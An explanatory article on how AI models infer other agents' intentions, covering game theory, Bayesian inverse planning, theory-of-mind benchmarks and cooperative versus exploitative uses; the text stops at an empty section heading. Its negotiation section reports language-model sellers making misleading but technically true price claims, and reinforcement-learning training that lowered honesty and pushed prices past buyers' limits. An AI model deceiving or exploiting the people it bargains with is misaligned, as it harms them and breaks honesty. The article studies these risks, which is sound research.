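# AI Models That Infer Other Agents' Intentions: Cooperative and Exploitative Uses

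## What does it mean for an AI system to infer another agent's intentions?

Intention inference means estimating another agent's goals, beliefs or plans from what that agent does or says. People do it when they judge whether an oncoming driver will give way, or how badly a shopkeeper wants to sell. AI systems do a version of it when they work out what a user meant by a vague request, or estimate how far the other side in a negotiation will move on price. Psychologists and game theorists studied the ability long before machines had any of it. Since about 2020, researchers in a field called cooperative AI have treated it as necessary for machines to work with people and with each other, but have also worried that it helps machines deceive and out-bargain people.

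*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer and a seller haggle over a kilogram of white rice. The buyer can get the same rice on the open market for $2.00 and so will not pay more. The seller can sell it there for $1.00 and so will not take less. Economists call these limits reservation prices, and the dollar between them is the surplus that a deal creates. Suppose the seller has an AI assistant that works out the buyer's limit from the buyer's bids and remarks. The assistant can propose $1.50, which splits the surplus evenly (here, the "Nash bargaining solution") and avoids the haggling, or it can hold out for $1.99. It needs the same estimate of the buyer's limit either way.

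### Opponent models and theory of mind

Opponent modelling means building a predictive model of another agent's behaviour, though the "opponent" may be a partner. Such a model need not represent mental states. It could be a tally of how often a buyer raises a bid after a refusal. Theory of mind is narrower, because it is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from those mental states. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) traces the term to a 1978 article by Premack and Woodruff, who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability.

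Success at a social task does not prove that a system has theory of mind. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) gives several examples. Programs mastered chess and Go through statistics and simulated experience, although people had argued that both games depend heavily on reasoning about the other player. Another program plays Coloured Trails, a negotiation game researchers use to study theory of mind, without explicitly modelling the other player's mind. In cooperative counting tasks, partners with an established routine do well without thinking about each other, as long as the rules and the partner stay the same.

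Inferring intentions also raises the question of whether a machine can have beliefs about beliefs. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) avoids this question by adopting the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which describes a system in terms of beliefs and goals when doing so helps explain and predict its behaviour. Miceli-Barone and colleagues likewise treat words such as "lying" and "honesty" as metaphors when they apply them to language models. The metaphor is enough for most practical questions, because a misleading price claim costs the buyer the same whether or not the seller has beliefs or intentions.

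Theory of mind is divided into orders by how many layers of reasoning about other minds it involves. An order-0 seller extrapolates from the buyer's past bids without considering what the buyer thinks. An order-1 seller considers what the buyer wants and believes. An order-2 seller considers what the buyer believes about the seller's own thinking, which makes bluffing possible. For example, an opening price of $1.95 makes sense if it persuades the buyer that the seller expects to get nearly that much elsewhere.

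Authors count these orders differently. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, uses "orders of intentionality", which include the thinker's own state, so "I think that you think" has two orders instead of one as on the scale above. By Street's count, most people manage five orders and few go further. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, cites evidence for at least seven levels in humans, so the human limit is unsettled.

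### Inference, influence and motive

To profit from knowing the buyer's limit, the seller must also be able to move the buyer towards it and have some reason to try. Discussions of "socially intelligent" AI often treat this knowledge, ability and motive as one thing, but several experiments from 2026 show how widely they can diverge.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language models negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. In some runs, they gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities. They scored each side's outcome from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal contract). When only the seller had the list, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The seller's drop is less than two standard errors and might be noise, but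 there is no sign that the list helped the seller.

The models' written reasoning identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly, but the models failed to use this knowledge to their advantage. Informed buyers passed 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation, and sellers got there more slowly. Sellers moved their offers towards what they believed the buyer wanted and asked for little in return. The final price followed the first price anyone mentioned much more closely than it followed either side's real priorities. Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to write down what it would give and what it would ask before every offer. Informed pairs failed to reach a deal more often (20% of the time, against 13%), and the deals they did reach were no more efficient.

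In the rice experiments, Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, through 80 negotiations each under every arrangement of which side knew the other's price limit. Informed sellers kept between 28% and 42% of the surplus and informed buyers between 32% and 37%, although bargaining theory predicts that a side that knows both limits will take most of it from a side that knows only its own. The informed agents did try to mislead. One seller with a true limit of $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price", and a language model acting as judge rated informed agents at roughly 1 on an honesty scale from 0 to 4, where 1 stands for claims that mislead while staying technically true. These claims had little effect on the price, and the informed side drifted towards whatever ambitious figure the uninformed side had opened with.

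In both studies the experimenters gave the models the information, so the studies tested what models do after the inference. The results describe particular models in the spring of 2026, and the gap may not last. Miceli-Barone and colleagues narrowed it by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, using its share of the surplus as the only reward. Trained buyers who knew the seller's limit shifted the price in their own favour by about 45% of the surplus. Trained sellers shifted it in theirs by 35% or 47%, depending on the training algorithm. With the algorithm that produced the 47% shift, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the typical buyer would have done better to walk away. Honesty ratings fell by 0.35 points for buyers and by as much as 0.72 for sellers, though the training did not reward deception directly.

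This does not isolate the effect of motive with the information held constant, because the untrained agents already had instructions to bargain, and training presumably gave them skill as well as a stronger push towards profit.

The prompt in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, states the agent's motive explicitly. It instructs a buyer agent to infer the seller's hidden type from price movements and language, then choose the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is u(p) = r − p for a deal at price p, where r is the buyer's own limit, and zero for no deal. Suppose the utility were instead a penalty for distance from the midpoint, u(p) = −|p − (r + s)/2|, where s is the seller's limit. The agent would still have to estimate s just as accurately, but it would aim for the fair price instead of the lowest one.

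In a real market, it is hard to separate an agent's skill at inferring intentions from its other abilities. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Some runs assigned each person either the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all the runs, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave such instructions. The model's capability therefore mattered more than its instructions. But a stronger model is also better at other tasks, such as writing an attractive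 advertisement, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the $2.68 came from inferring the other side's intentions.

### Four games

Game theorists reduce situations like these to tables of payoffs. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the player who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who chooses the column. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

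In the **prisoner's dilemma**, each player cooperates or defects. The payoffs here and in the stag hunt come from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a better result whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. In a single round, even a perfect prediction of the other's move doesn't change the best reply. Prediction matters when the game repeats, because a player can reward cooperation and punish defection in later rounds. But deeper insight into each other's reasoning can also prevent cooperation. If both players know which round is the last, and each knows that the other knows, and so on far enough, they can reason backwards from defection in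 the last round and defect from the start.

In the **stag hunt**, two hunters can bring down a stag together or each settle for a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

The stag hunt has two equilibria, one in which both players hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. If p is the probability that the other player hunts stag, then hunting stag yields p − 1.2(1 − p) on average, which beats the zero payoff from hunting hare only when p is above about 0.55. Each player's better choice therefore depends on their estimate of the other's intentions, and both gain when each correctly expects the other to hunt stag.

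**Matching pennies** is a game of pure conflict. Each player shows heads or tails, and the row player wins if the coins match.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In equilibrium, both players choose at random and break even on average. A row player who can predict the other player's coin 60% of the time wins 0.2 per round on average, and the other player loses the same amount.

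In the **trust game**, an investor first chooses whether to keep $10 or send it to a trustee. Sending the money triples it, and the trustee then chooses whether to share the $30 or keep it.

| | Trustee shares | Trustee keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor sends** | 15, 15 | 0, 30 |
| **Investor holds back** | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |

A trustee who cares only about money keeps everything, and an investor who foresees this sends nothing. An investor who wants only the highest average return should send the money when the chance of a fair split is above two thirds. An investor who judges character well profits, and so does a trustee who knows how to look trustworthy.

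The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In the stag hunt, their interests almost entirely agree. Pure conflict, as in chess and poker, is less common. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* cites a classification of two-player, two-choice games into 144 types, and in the overwhelming majority the players have at least some interest in common.

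### The dual-use claim

"Dual-use" began as a Cold War export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. It now covers any technology that serves both benign and harmful ends. In 2020, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* applied the idea, though not the term, to understanding other agents. It argued that such understanding is often essential for both cooperation and coercion, since "understanding a target's weaknesses and vulnerabilities confers an important advantage". In March 2022, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin gave a talk on a practical implication, "differential progress" (advancing the helpful abilities ahead of the dangerous ones), in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* seminars.

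The foundation, which funds research in the field, now teaches the claim to newcomers. The course unit *Back-fire Risks* compares theory of mind, which supports cooperation but also manipulation and deception, to the ability to make commitments, which supports promises but also threats. Street cites evidence that children become more cooperative as their theory of mind develops, but also studies of bullying that found better theory of mind in ringleaders than in their followers or victims. Both findings are correlations, and children change in many other ways as they grow. Street also cites negotiation experiments with artificial agents, in which each added order of theory of mind raised an agent's score, up to five orders of intentionality.

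Ward calls theory of mind "in a sense, 'dual-use'" and makes a stronger claim about its harmful uses, that manipulation and deception *require* it. Whether that is right depends on how broadly the term is defined. Deception in the strict sense, with an intention to cause a false belief, does seem to require some representation of the victim's beliefs. But a system that tries thousands of sales messages and keeps whichever ones work can exploit a buyer's weakness without representing any beliefs. If "understanding" includes this kind of blind adaptation, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* deliberately defines it, the claim is easier to defend but much less informative.

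The simplest objection to calling intention inference dual-use is that almost any useful capability is dual-use. Embezzlers use arithmetic, for example, and con artists use fluent writing. The course unit nearly concedes this by applying the label to essentially every capability that gives influence over others. A label that applies to everything can't help anyone decide what to build or what to hold back. *Cooperative AI*, an introductory essay on the field, grants that the capabilities are dangerous but argues that other parts of AI research are developing them anyway, so the remaining job is to encourage good uses and suppress bad ones. That is a fair answer to someone who wants the field to stop, but it doesn't make the label more informative.

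The claim is informative only if it specifies whether better inference adds more to cooperation or to exploitation, and under what conditions. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* offers a hopeful guess that when everyone gets better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel out, as when both players in a chess match train harder, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. This argument openly assumes that everyone improves. Anthropic's marketplace did not meet that condition. Half the agents in the mixed runs were weaker on average, and the people they represented got worse prices without noticing. On a seven-point scale with 4 as the fair middle, participants rated the fairness of deals made by Haiku, the weaker model, at 4.06 and those made by Opus at 4.05.

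## How is the inference done, and how well do current models do it?

An agent has to infer another agent's intentions from the moves, prices and messages it observes, working backwards to the goals and beliefs that probably produced them. Researchers have programmed this inference as an explicit probability calculation, which sometimes includes a simulation of the other agent's reasoning. They have also trained neural networks on records of behaviour. Today they mostly give a language model the transcript and let it infer what it can.

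### Bayesian inverse planning

Inverse planning reverses ordinary planning by starting from an agent's actions and inferring its goal. The observer lists the goals the agent might have, works out what a fairly sensible agent with each goal would do, and gives more weight to the goals that make the observed action likely. The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed the method as a model of how people understand each other. In their 2011 food-truck experiment, a hungry student walks past one truck to see what is parked around the corner, finds a second truck there, and goes back to the first. People conclude that the student was hoping for a third truck that hadn't come that day, and the model gave the same result.

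The reweighting follows Bayes' rule:

P(type | action) = P(action | type) × P(type) / P(action)

The prior, P(type), is the observer's belief before seeing the action, and the posterior, P(type | action), is the belief afterwards. P(action | type) is the probability that an agent of that type would act this way, and P(action) is the overall probability of the action across all types. In inverse planning, a planner computes P(action | type), usually by making it proportional to exp(β × value), where "value" is how well the action serves that type's goal. A higher β means the agent picks its best action more reliably. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, so the observer learns nothing about its type from its behaviour.

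Suppose a partner is either a reciprocator, who cooperates with probability 0.9, or an exploiter, who cooperates with probability 0.2, and the observer thinks the two equally likely. After one cooperative move, the probability that the partner is a reciprocator is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

A second cooperative move raises the probability to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.04) ≈ 0.95. Each cooperative move multiplies the odds by 4.5 and each defection divides them by 8, so one defection after two cooperative moves would lower the probability to about 0.72.

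To choose an action, the observer forecasts the other agent's next move by averaging over both types. After two cooperative moves, the forecast probability of cooperation is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.87. The table shows what this forecast is worth in the stag hunt and in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before.

| Cooperative moves seen | P(reciprocator) | Forecast of cooperation | Average payoff from hunting stag | Average payoff from cheating in the prisoner's dilemma |
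|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.30 |

In the stag hunt, the evidence gives an agent that was nearly undecided a good reason to join the hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent does better by defecting whatever it predicts the other player will do, so the posterior doesn't create the temptation to cheat, but it does help the agent choose whom to cheat. If the agent could earn 1 by doing something else, it would decline to play with a stranger (expected payoff 0.83) but would seek out and cheat someone with a record of cooperating (1.16 or more).

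The list of types limits how accurate the posterior can be. A patient exploiter who cooperates 90% of the time while the stakes are low produces the same evidence as a reciprocator, so no number of low-stakes moves will distinguish them.

### Recursive models

The calculation above assumes that the partner acts out of habit, but the partner may also be modelling the observer. Behavioural game theory describes this with level-k reasoning, in which an agent at level k chooses its action on the assumption that the others reason at level k − 1. In matching pennies, for example, the row player wins if the coins match. If an unreflective column player, at level 0, tends to show heads, a level-1 row player shows heads to match. A level-2 column player expects this and shows tails, so a level-3 row player shows tails too. But that level-3 player loses to a level-0 column player who shows heads. The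 row player needs to reason exactly one level above its opponent, so it must also infer the opponent's level, which it can do with Bayes' rule by treating each level as a type.

Interactive POMDPs, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, add uncertainty about the world. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of planning when some facts are hidden.) The agent keeps probabilities over the hidden facts and also over possible models of the other agent, each with its own goals and beliefs, which may include beliefs about the first agent. On every turn it

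1. solves each model's planning problem to predict what the other agent will do,
2. updates its picture of the world from what it then observes,
3. works out what the other agent probably observed, and updates the beliefs inside each model,
4. gives more weight to the models that fit the evidence, and picks its own best action.

The nesting of agents' models of each other has to end at some level, usually with a simple agent that doesn't model anyone. Each extra level means solving another planning problem for every candidate model of the other agent, so exact solutions are practical only for very small problems.

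### From trained predictors to language models

In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a system to predict agents' behaviour instead of programming the predictions by hand. The system was trained on the behaviour of simulated agents in small grid worlds. One network summarised an agent's character from its past episodes, a second summarised what it had done so far in the current episode, and a third used both summaries to predict its next moves. The researchers also gave the system a version of the Sally-Anne test, in which psychologists ask a child where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved from a basket to a box while Sally was away. When an object was moved while an agent couldn't see it, the system predicted that the agent would head for the old location, although nobody had programmed in the idea of a belief. But it had learned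 from many examples of similar agents in similar worlds, and there was little reason to expect it to work elsewhere.

Language models learn to infer intentions by training on ordinary text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) suggests that much of this ability comes from fiction, since a story like *Little Red Riding Hood* makes sense only to a reader who keeps track of what the girl doesn't know. When used, the model receives a conversation or story in its prompt and predicts the text that comes next. It may state an agent's belief or intention when asked, or write a reply that fits one without stating it. Its weights do not change, so anything it learns about a particular partner comes from the prompt.

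This works in far more situations than a hand-built model, but it has no explicit prior or list of types to inspect. Some developers add part of that structure back. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ToM-agent that keeps several hypotheses about its partner in a persuasion dialogue. It compares the reply each hypothesis predicts with the actual reply, revises the hypotheses, and bases its next message on the one it is most confident in.

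### Scores on theory-of-mind tests

Studies in Nguyen's survey found that GPT-4-era models matched children aged seven to ten, or adults, on some standard tests. Other studies found that small changes to a familiar story could make the models fail. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a typical error, in which a story resembles the Sally-Anne test and the model answers as if the character's belief were false when it is true.

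*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task adapted from psychology. The Llama 2 models of 2023 scored between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max passed 80%. Most models scored near the maximum on questions about emotions, desires and non-literal speech, but the median was about 20% on questions about what another person can see or perceive. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the models probably favored a particular wrong answer. Scores on older types of task clustered around 90–100%, so those tasks no longer separate good models from very good ones. GPT-5.1 generated many of the questions, which people then checked, and this may have raised its own score.

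The upward trend does not appear in the October 2026 results of Chung and colleagues, who combined 11,117 questions from nine existing benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 70.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 65.4%, while a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 71.6%. Three years of development probably brought some improvement, but the models had to answer with only the label of an option, which may have held back newer models that do better when they reason at length. Results also varied by test. GPT-5.6-Luna scored well above GPT-3.5 on deeply nested beliefs (64.9% against 55.8%) but below it on predicting behaviour (49.7% against 55.2%). None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

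A model can answer some questions about nested beliefs correctly without working through each layer. For example, "Where does Ann think Ben thinks Carl thinks the ball is?" appears to test third-order theory of mind, but the right answer may just be where the ball is, or where Ann thinks it is. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) calls such questions shortcut-solvable. A benchmark with many of them will overstate how deeply a model can reason about other minds.

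### Answering questions and adapting to a partner

Better questions would not satisfy Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken for language models. Someone who can predict what another person will do normally uses that prediction when deciding how to act, so psychologists can get away with testing the prediction alone. Language models don't reliably have this consistency. Riemer and colleagues therefore distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting another agent's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to it. They measure the functional kind by regret:

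regret per round = (1/T) × Σ (r* − r)

Here T is the number of rounds, r is the agent's reward in a round, and r* is the reward that the best possible strategy against this partner would have earned.

In the simplest experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a program that always made the same move. With 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, perfect play has a regret of 0 and random play a regret of 1. Llama-2 70B predicted the program's moves with 96.8% accuracy but played little better than random, with a regret of 0.97. A simple learning program that kept counts of past moves had a regret of 0.08. Even when the researchers told Llama-3 70B the opponent's next move, its regret was 0.24.

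A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of only 0.07, but when asked for predictions it was right just 63.7% of the time. Its regret rose to 0.91 against an opponent that responded to its moves.

These results are good evidence that a high score on questions doesn't guarantee good play. They are weaker evidence about theory of mind itself, because a model can also lose points by misreading the payoffs or losing track of a long history. A program that merely counts moves has excellent functional theory of mind by this definition. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they care about what an agent can do, not how it does it. But this makes their measure closer to opponent modelling than to what psychologists mean by theory of mind. The models are also old, so it matters whether newer tests find the same gap.

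Small models can recognise what a character knows but fail to use it to predict what the character will do. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tests this with scenarios such as a shopper picking up a sealed tube of crisps that have gone mouldy. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what characters knew or didn't know 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, when guessing between the two options would score about 50%. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised this to 63.2%, so it could often make the right prediction but did not reliably use the mental state unprompted. The gap was much smaller on a second benchmark, and on a third, one model did better on questions that required applying a mental state than on those that only required recognising one.

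*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-Pro, as teams of agents in a simulated house. Each agent had private information, could enter only some rooms and could send only a few messages. On the hard tasks, no model succeeded in all three attempts at any task, although the models correctly answered 45% of questions about what their partners knew. In one failure, an agent that knew which cabinet to use told its partners only after they had put the object on the wrong one. The researchers had first checked that agents could finish each task when they shared all the information, so clumsy movement probably doesn't explain the failures.

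The comparison of 0% with 45% exaggerates the gap, because the 0% counts only tasks completed in all three attempts, while the 45% is an average. When both are averaged, the models completed 3–8% of the hard tasks and correctly answered 32–63% of the questions. Juneja and colleagues also generated the hard tasks mostly from examples that a set of current models had failed, and two of those models, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v3.2, were among the seven they tested. On the standard tasks, the two Gemini models were better at acting than at answering questions. Gemini-Flash, for example, completed 42.5% of attempts and correctly answered 27.5% of the questions.

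A word game from Google gives the clearest sign of progress. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) paired each of 14 models with a copy of itself. Each copy received a profession and the same four words, and the two had to choose the same word without communicating. Suppose one is a pilot and the other a sailor, and the words are "cockpit", "anchor", "navigation" and "house". If both know both professions, "navigation" is the natural choice. If only the pilot knows the other's profession, and both know this, the pilot should choose "anchor", because the sailor has no reason to choose "cockpit". If neither knows the other's profession, both should choose "house", because it is the only word that isn't tied to a profession.

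Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two situations. Most of the other models, which were smaller, scored 20–30% when only one player knew the other's profession, usually because the informed player didn't consider that the partner lacked this information. When neither player knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also written the word lists, so its own associations probably gave it an advantage, but that can't easily explain why it switched to the partner's word when only the partner was uninformed. Models seldom fail such games because they misunderstand the rules. Earlier studies cited in *ToMAS* (2026) found that models scored above 80% on questions about a coordination setting and below 40% on questions about what a partner knew.

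### Beliefs inside the network

Behaviour alone cannot settle whether a model tracks beliefs or has picked up surface patterns, so some researchers use probes, simple classifiers trained to detect particular information in a network's internal activity. In a 2024 study that van Duijn and colleagues discuss, probes on two 7-billion-parameter models could detect what a character believed separately from what was true. Shifting the internal activity along the directions the probes had found changed the models' answers, including on tasks the probes had not been trained for. A second study found that these representations were more reliable in larger models, but that irrelevant changes to the prompt disturbed how models represented other people's beliefs much more than how they represented the facts.

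*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model looks up what a character believes. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. As the model reads, it labels each character, container and drink as first or second, and stores the character and container labels alongside the drink. When asked the question, it uses the character and container to find the right label, such as "second drink", and then looks back to find which drink that was.

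To test this account, Prakash and colleagues copied internal activity from a run on one story into a run on another. The correct answer was "tea" in the source story and "coffee" in the receiving story. If the copied activity held the label "first drink", the model should answer with the receiving story's first drink, which was beer. In Llama-3-70B, copying activity from layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", which was wrong for both stories. Copying from after layer 56 made it answer "tea", because by then the network had replaced the label with the word itself. A model relying on loose word associations would be very unlikely to behave this way.

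A study by an AI research system, *Mechanist* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It found separate attention heads (the components that move information between words) for what the model represents as true and for what someone else believes. Adjusting these heads changed which of the two beliefs the model used.

These findings are strong evidence that some models represent beliefs and use them to answer questions, but they don't show that models infer intentions. Prakash and colleagues' stories state who did what and who could see it, and the analysis covers only stories the model got right. The labelling method is also a general way to track information in a text, and would work just as well for tracking which box holds which tool. Working out a buyer's limit from a series of bids is a different and harder problem.

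The evidence also doesn't explain why models so often fail to act on what they can report. Van Duijn and colleagues list three possibilities: the model lacks the ability, it has the ability but doesn't use it without a cue, or it has the representations but they aren't connected to its choice of action. The improvement after a reminder supports the second explanation, at least in small models. A direct test would change a belief represented in the model during a cooperative game such as Hanabi, where nobody asks about beliefs, and see whether the model's next move changes. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no such test.

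## Does modelling a partner's intentions improve coordination?

In most comparisons, agents that model their partners coordinate better than similar agents that don't, but many of the gains are modest. In some games, two agents that reason about each other do worse than a pair in which only one reasons about the other.

### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Self-interested agents can sustain cooperation through reciprocity, and the best-known reciprocal strategies are simple rules. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats a move after a good outcome and switches after a bad one. Neither rule depends on why the other player defected, and both require a game with one move labelled "cooperate" and another labelled "defect".

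Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), replaced these rules with an agent that infers what other players value. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator, and it chooses the action with the highest utility under this formula:

U = own payoff + Σ (B × other player's payoff)

The sum is over the other players, and B is the probability that a given player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. The agent therefore cares about each player only to the extent that it believes that player is one too.

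Suppose Alice and Bob take turns, and on each turn a player can give up 1 to give the other 3. A Reciprocator weights the other player's payoff by B, the probability it assigns to that player being a Reciprocator, so it gives when −1 + 3B is positive, or when B is above one third. Bob is a Reciprocator and starts with B = 0.5 for Alice. He splits the remaining probability equally between a selfish type, which values only its own payoff, and an altruistic type, which values everyone's payoff equally. Players make a random mistake 2.5% of the time.

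If Alice moves first and keeps her money, she is probably selfish, because the other two types would keep it only by mistake. Under Bayes' rule, Bob's B falls to about 0.02, so he gives her nothing. But if Bob had refused to give on an earlier turn, Alice's refusal would be weaker evidence that she is selfish, because a Reciprocator in her position would have concluded that Bob was selfish and refused too. Bob can then rule out only the altruistic type, so his B rises to about 0.66 and he gives on his next turn. This is order-2 reasoning, since it depends on what Alice believes about Bob.

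Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid computing nested beliefs by keeping one shared set of beliefs for each group of players, based on the events that everyone in the group saw. This works only if the players actually saw the same events.

The Reciprocator agent was tested in simulated evolution, in which types that earn more spread through a population of ten players. The players faced randomly generated games that differed in the number of options and in their costs and benefits. Selfish players won when each pair met for only one or two rounds, but the Reciprocator became the most common type when pairs met for three or more. With nine rounds, it stayed ahead of the selfish type as long as players made mistakes less than 30% of the time.

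In other simulations, players never met twice but could watch each other's games. The Reciprocator won if enough of the games were public, even when players made mistakes more than 20% of the time. It was much less robust to mistakes in what players saw, and lost to selfish players once the rate of these mistakes reached 7.5%. Players who have seen different events form different beliefs, but each still assumes that the others share its own.

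Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also tested the Reciprocator against tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and other established strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Without the Reciprocator, players who always defected took over except in the most favourable conditions, such as long games with few mistakes. Adding it allowed cooperation to survive in shorter games, with more mistakes and with smaller benefits, and it was the most common strategy in nearly every condition.

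These simulations don't isolate the effect of inference, because the Reciprocator also differs from the selfish player in its values. The altruistic player gives to selfish players too, which shows that caring about others is not enough without inference. The simulations have no selfish player that makes the same inferences and cooperates just long enough to pass as a Reciprocator. The selfish type takes the best payoff in the current game, which makes it easy to detect. The Reciprocator also started with a list of every type in the competition, which an agent among strangers would not have.

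### Training a language model to predict its partner

Language-model agents often plan their next step without considering what their partner will do. Researchers often study this in Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a kitchen and score points by delivering soup. For example, both agents may go to fetch a dish when the soup needs only one.

Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *TOM2VEC*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to anticipate its partner's reasoning. The method, ToM2Vec, works as follows:

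1. Two copies of the model play together, and the partner writes out its reasoning before it moves.
2. The researchers condense that reasoning into ten vectors (lists of numbers) taken from the network's internal activity.
3. They train the other copy to produce the same ten vectors from what it can see for itself.
4. In later games, the trained agent generates its ten vectors before it reasons and acts.

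Training rewarded the model only for predicting the vectors accurately, not for scoring well in the game. Sivakumaran and colleagues compared the trained model with the untrained model, a model prompted to think about its partner, and a model trained to describe its partner's reasoning in words.

| Test | Untrained | Prompted | Trained in words | ToM2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, average score | 94.7 | 96.4 | 97.6 | 106.7 |
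| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 62% | 68% | 64% | 71% |
| Hanabi, score out of 25 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| Decrypto, decoding a teammate's clues | 10.4% | 12.8% | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| Decrypto, intercepting the other team's code | 87.4% | 88.2% | 93.0% | 93.5% |

The strongest result comes from Overcooked, where ToM2Vec beat the untrained model by a statistically significant margin in all three kitchens, with 30 games played in each. An agent given its partner's actual intention and next action scored 117.7, and ToM2Vec achieved about half that agent's improvement. ToM2Vec also improved scores with partners that had played no part in the training. The average score rose from about 167 to 185 with GPT-5.4 and from about 81 to 89 with Google's small Gemma-4 model.

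The negotiation result is much less certain. Six parties with private preferences negotiated several issues, and a deal needed the consent of at least five. The rise from 62% to 71% comes from 100 negotiations per method and is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.078). The difference between ToM2Vec and a simple prompt could easily be chance (p = 0.607). Sivakumaran and colleagues describe the negotiation gains as significant in their main text, but their appendix contradicts this for the share of deals.

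In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to work out what to play from a few hints. ToM2Vec clearly beat the untrained model, but its lead over the model trained in words was not significant, and it scored less than half of the available points.

The training improved the model's inferences. When Sivakumaran and colleagues paused Overcooked games to ask which task the partner was trying to complete, ToM2Vec was right 62.3% of the time and the untrained model 53.0%. When they asked what the partner believed the agent was doing, the figures were 52.3% and 41.7%. Guessing would score 16.7% on both questions. These results make it more likely that better inference caused the higher game scores, though training on a partner's reasoning could also teach a model to play better in general. A more direct test would be to give the agent vectors for the wrong partner in the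 middle of a game and see whether its score falls.

ToM2Vec helped agents compete as well as cooperate. In Decrypto, one player gives clues to a secret code, a teammate tries to decode them, and an opposing interceptor tries to crack the code. The method improved both decoding and interception. In the negotiations, the ToM2Vec agent's own score rose from 59.2 to 65.6, while the average across all parties rose from 54.7 to 59.2. The agent trained in words produced the same group average but scored 60.8 itself. If that difference is real, ToM2Vec's advantage over training in words benefited the agent but not the group as a whole.

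### Turning a prediction into a change of plan

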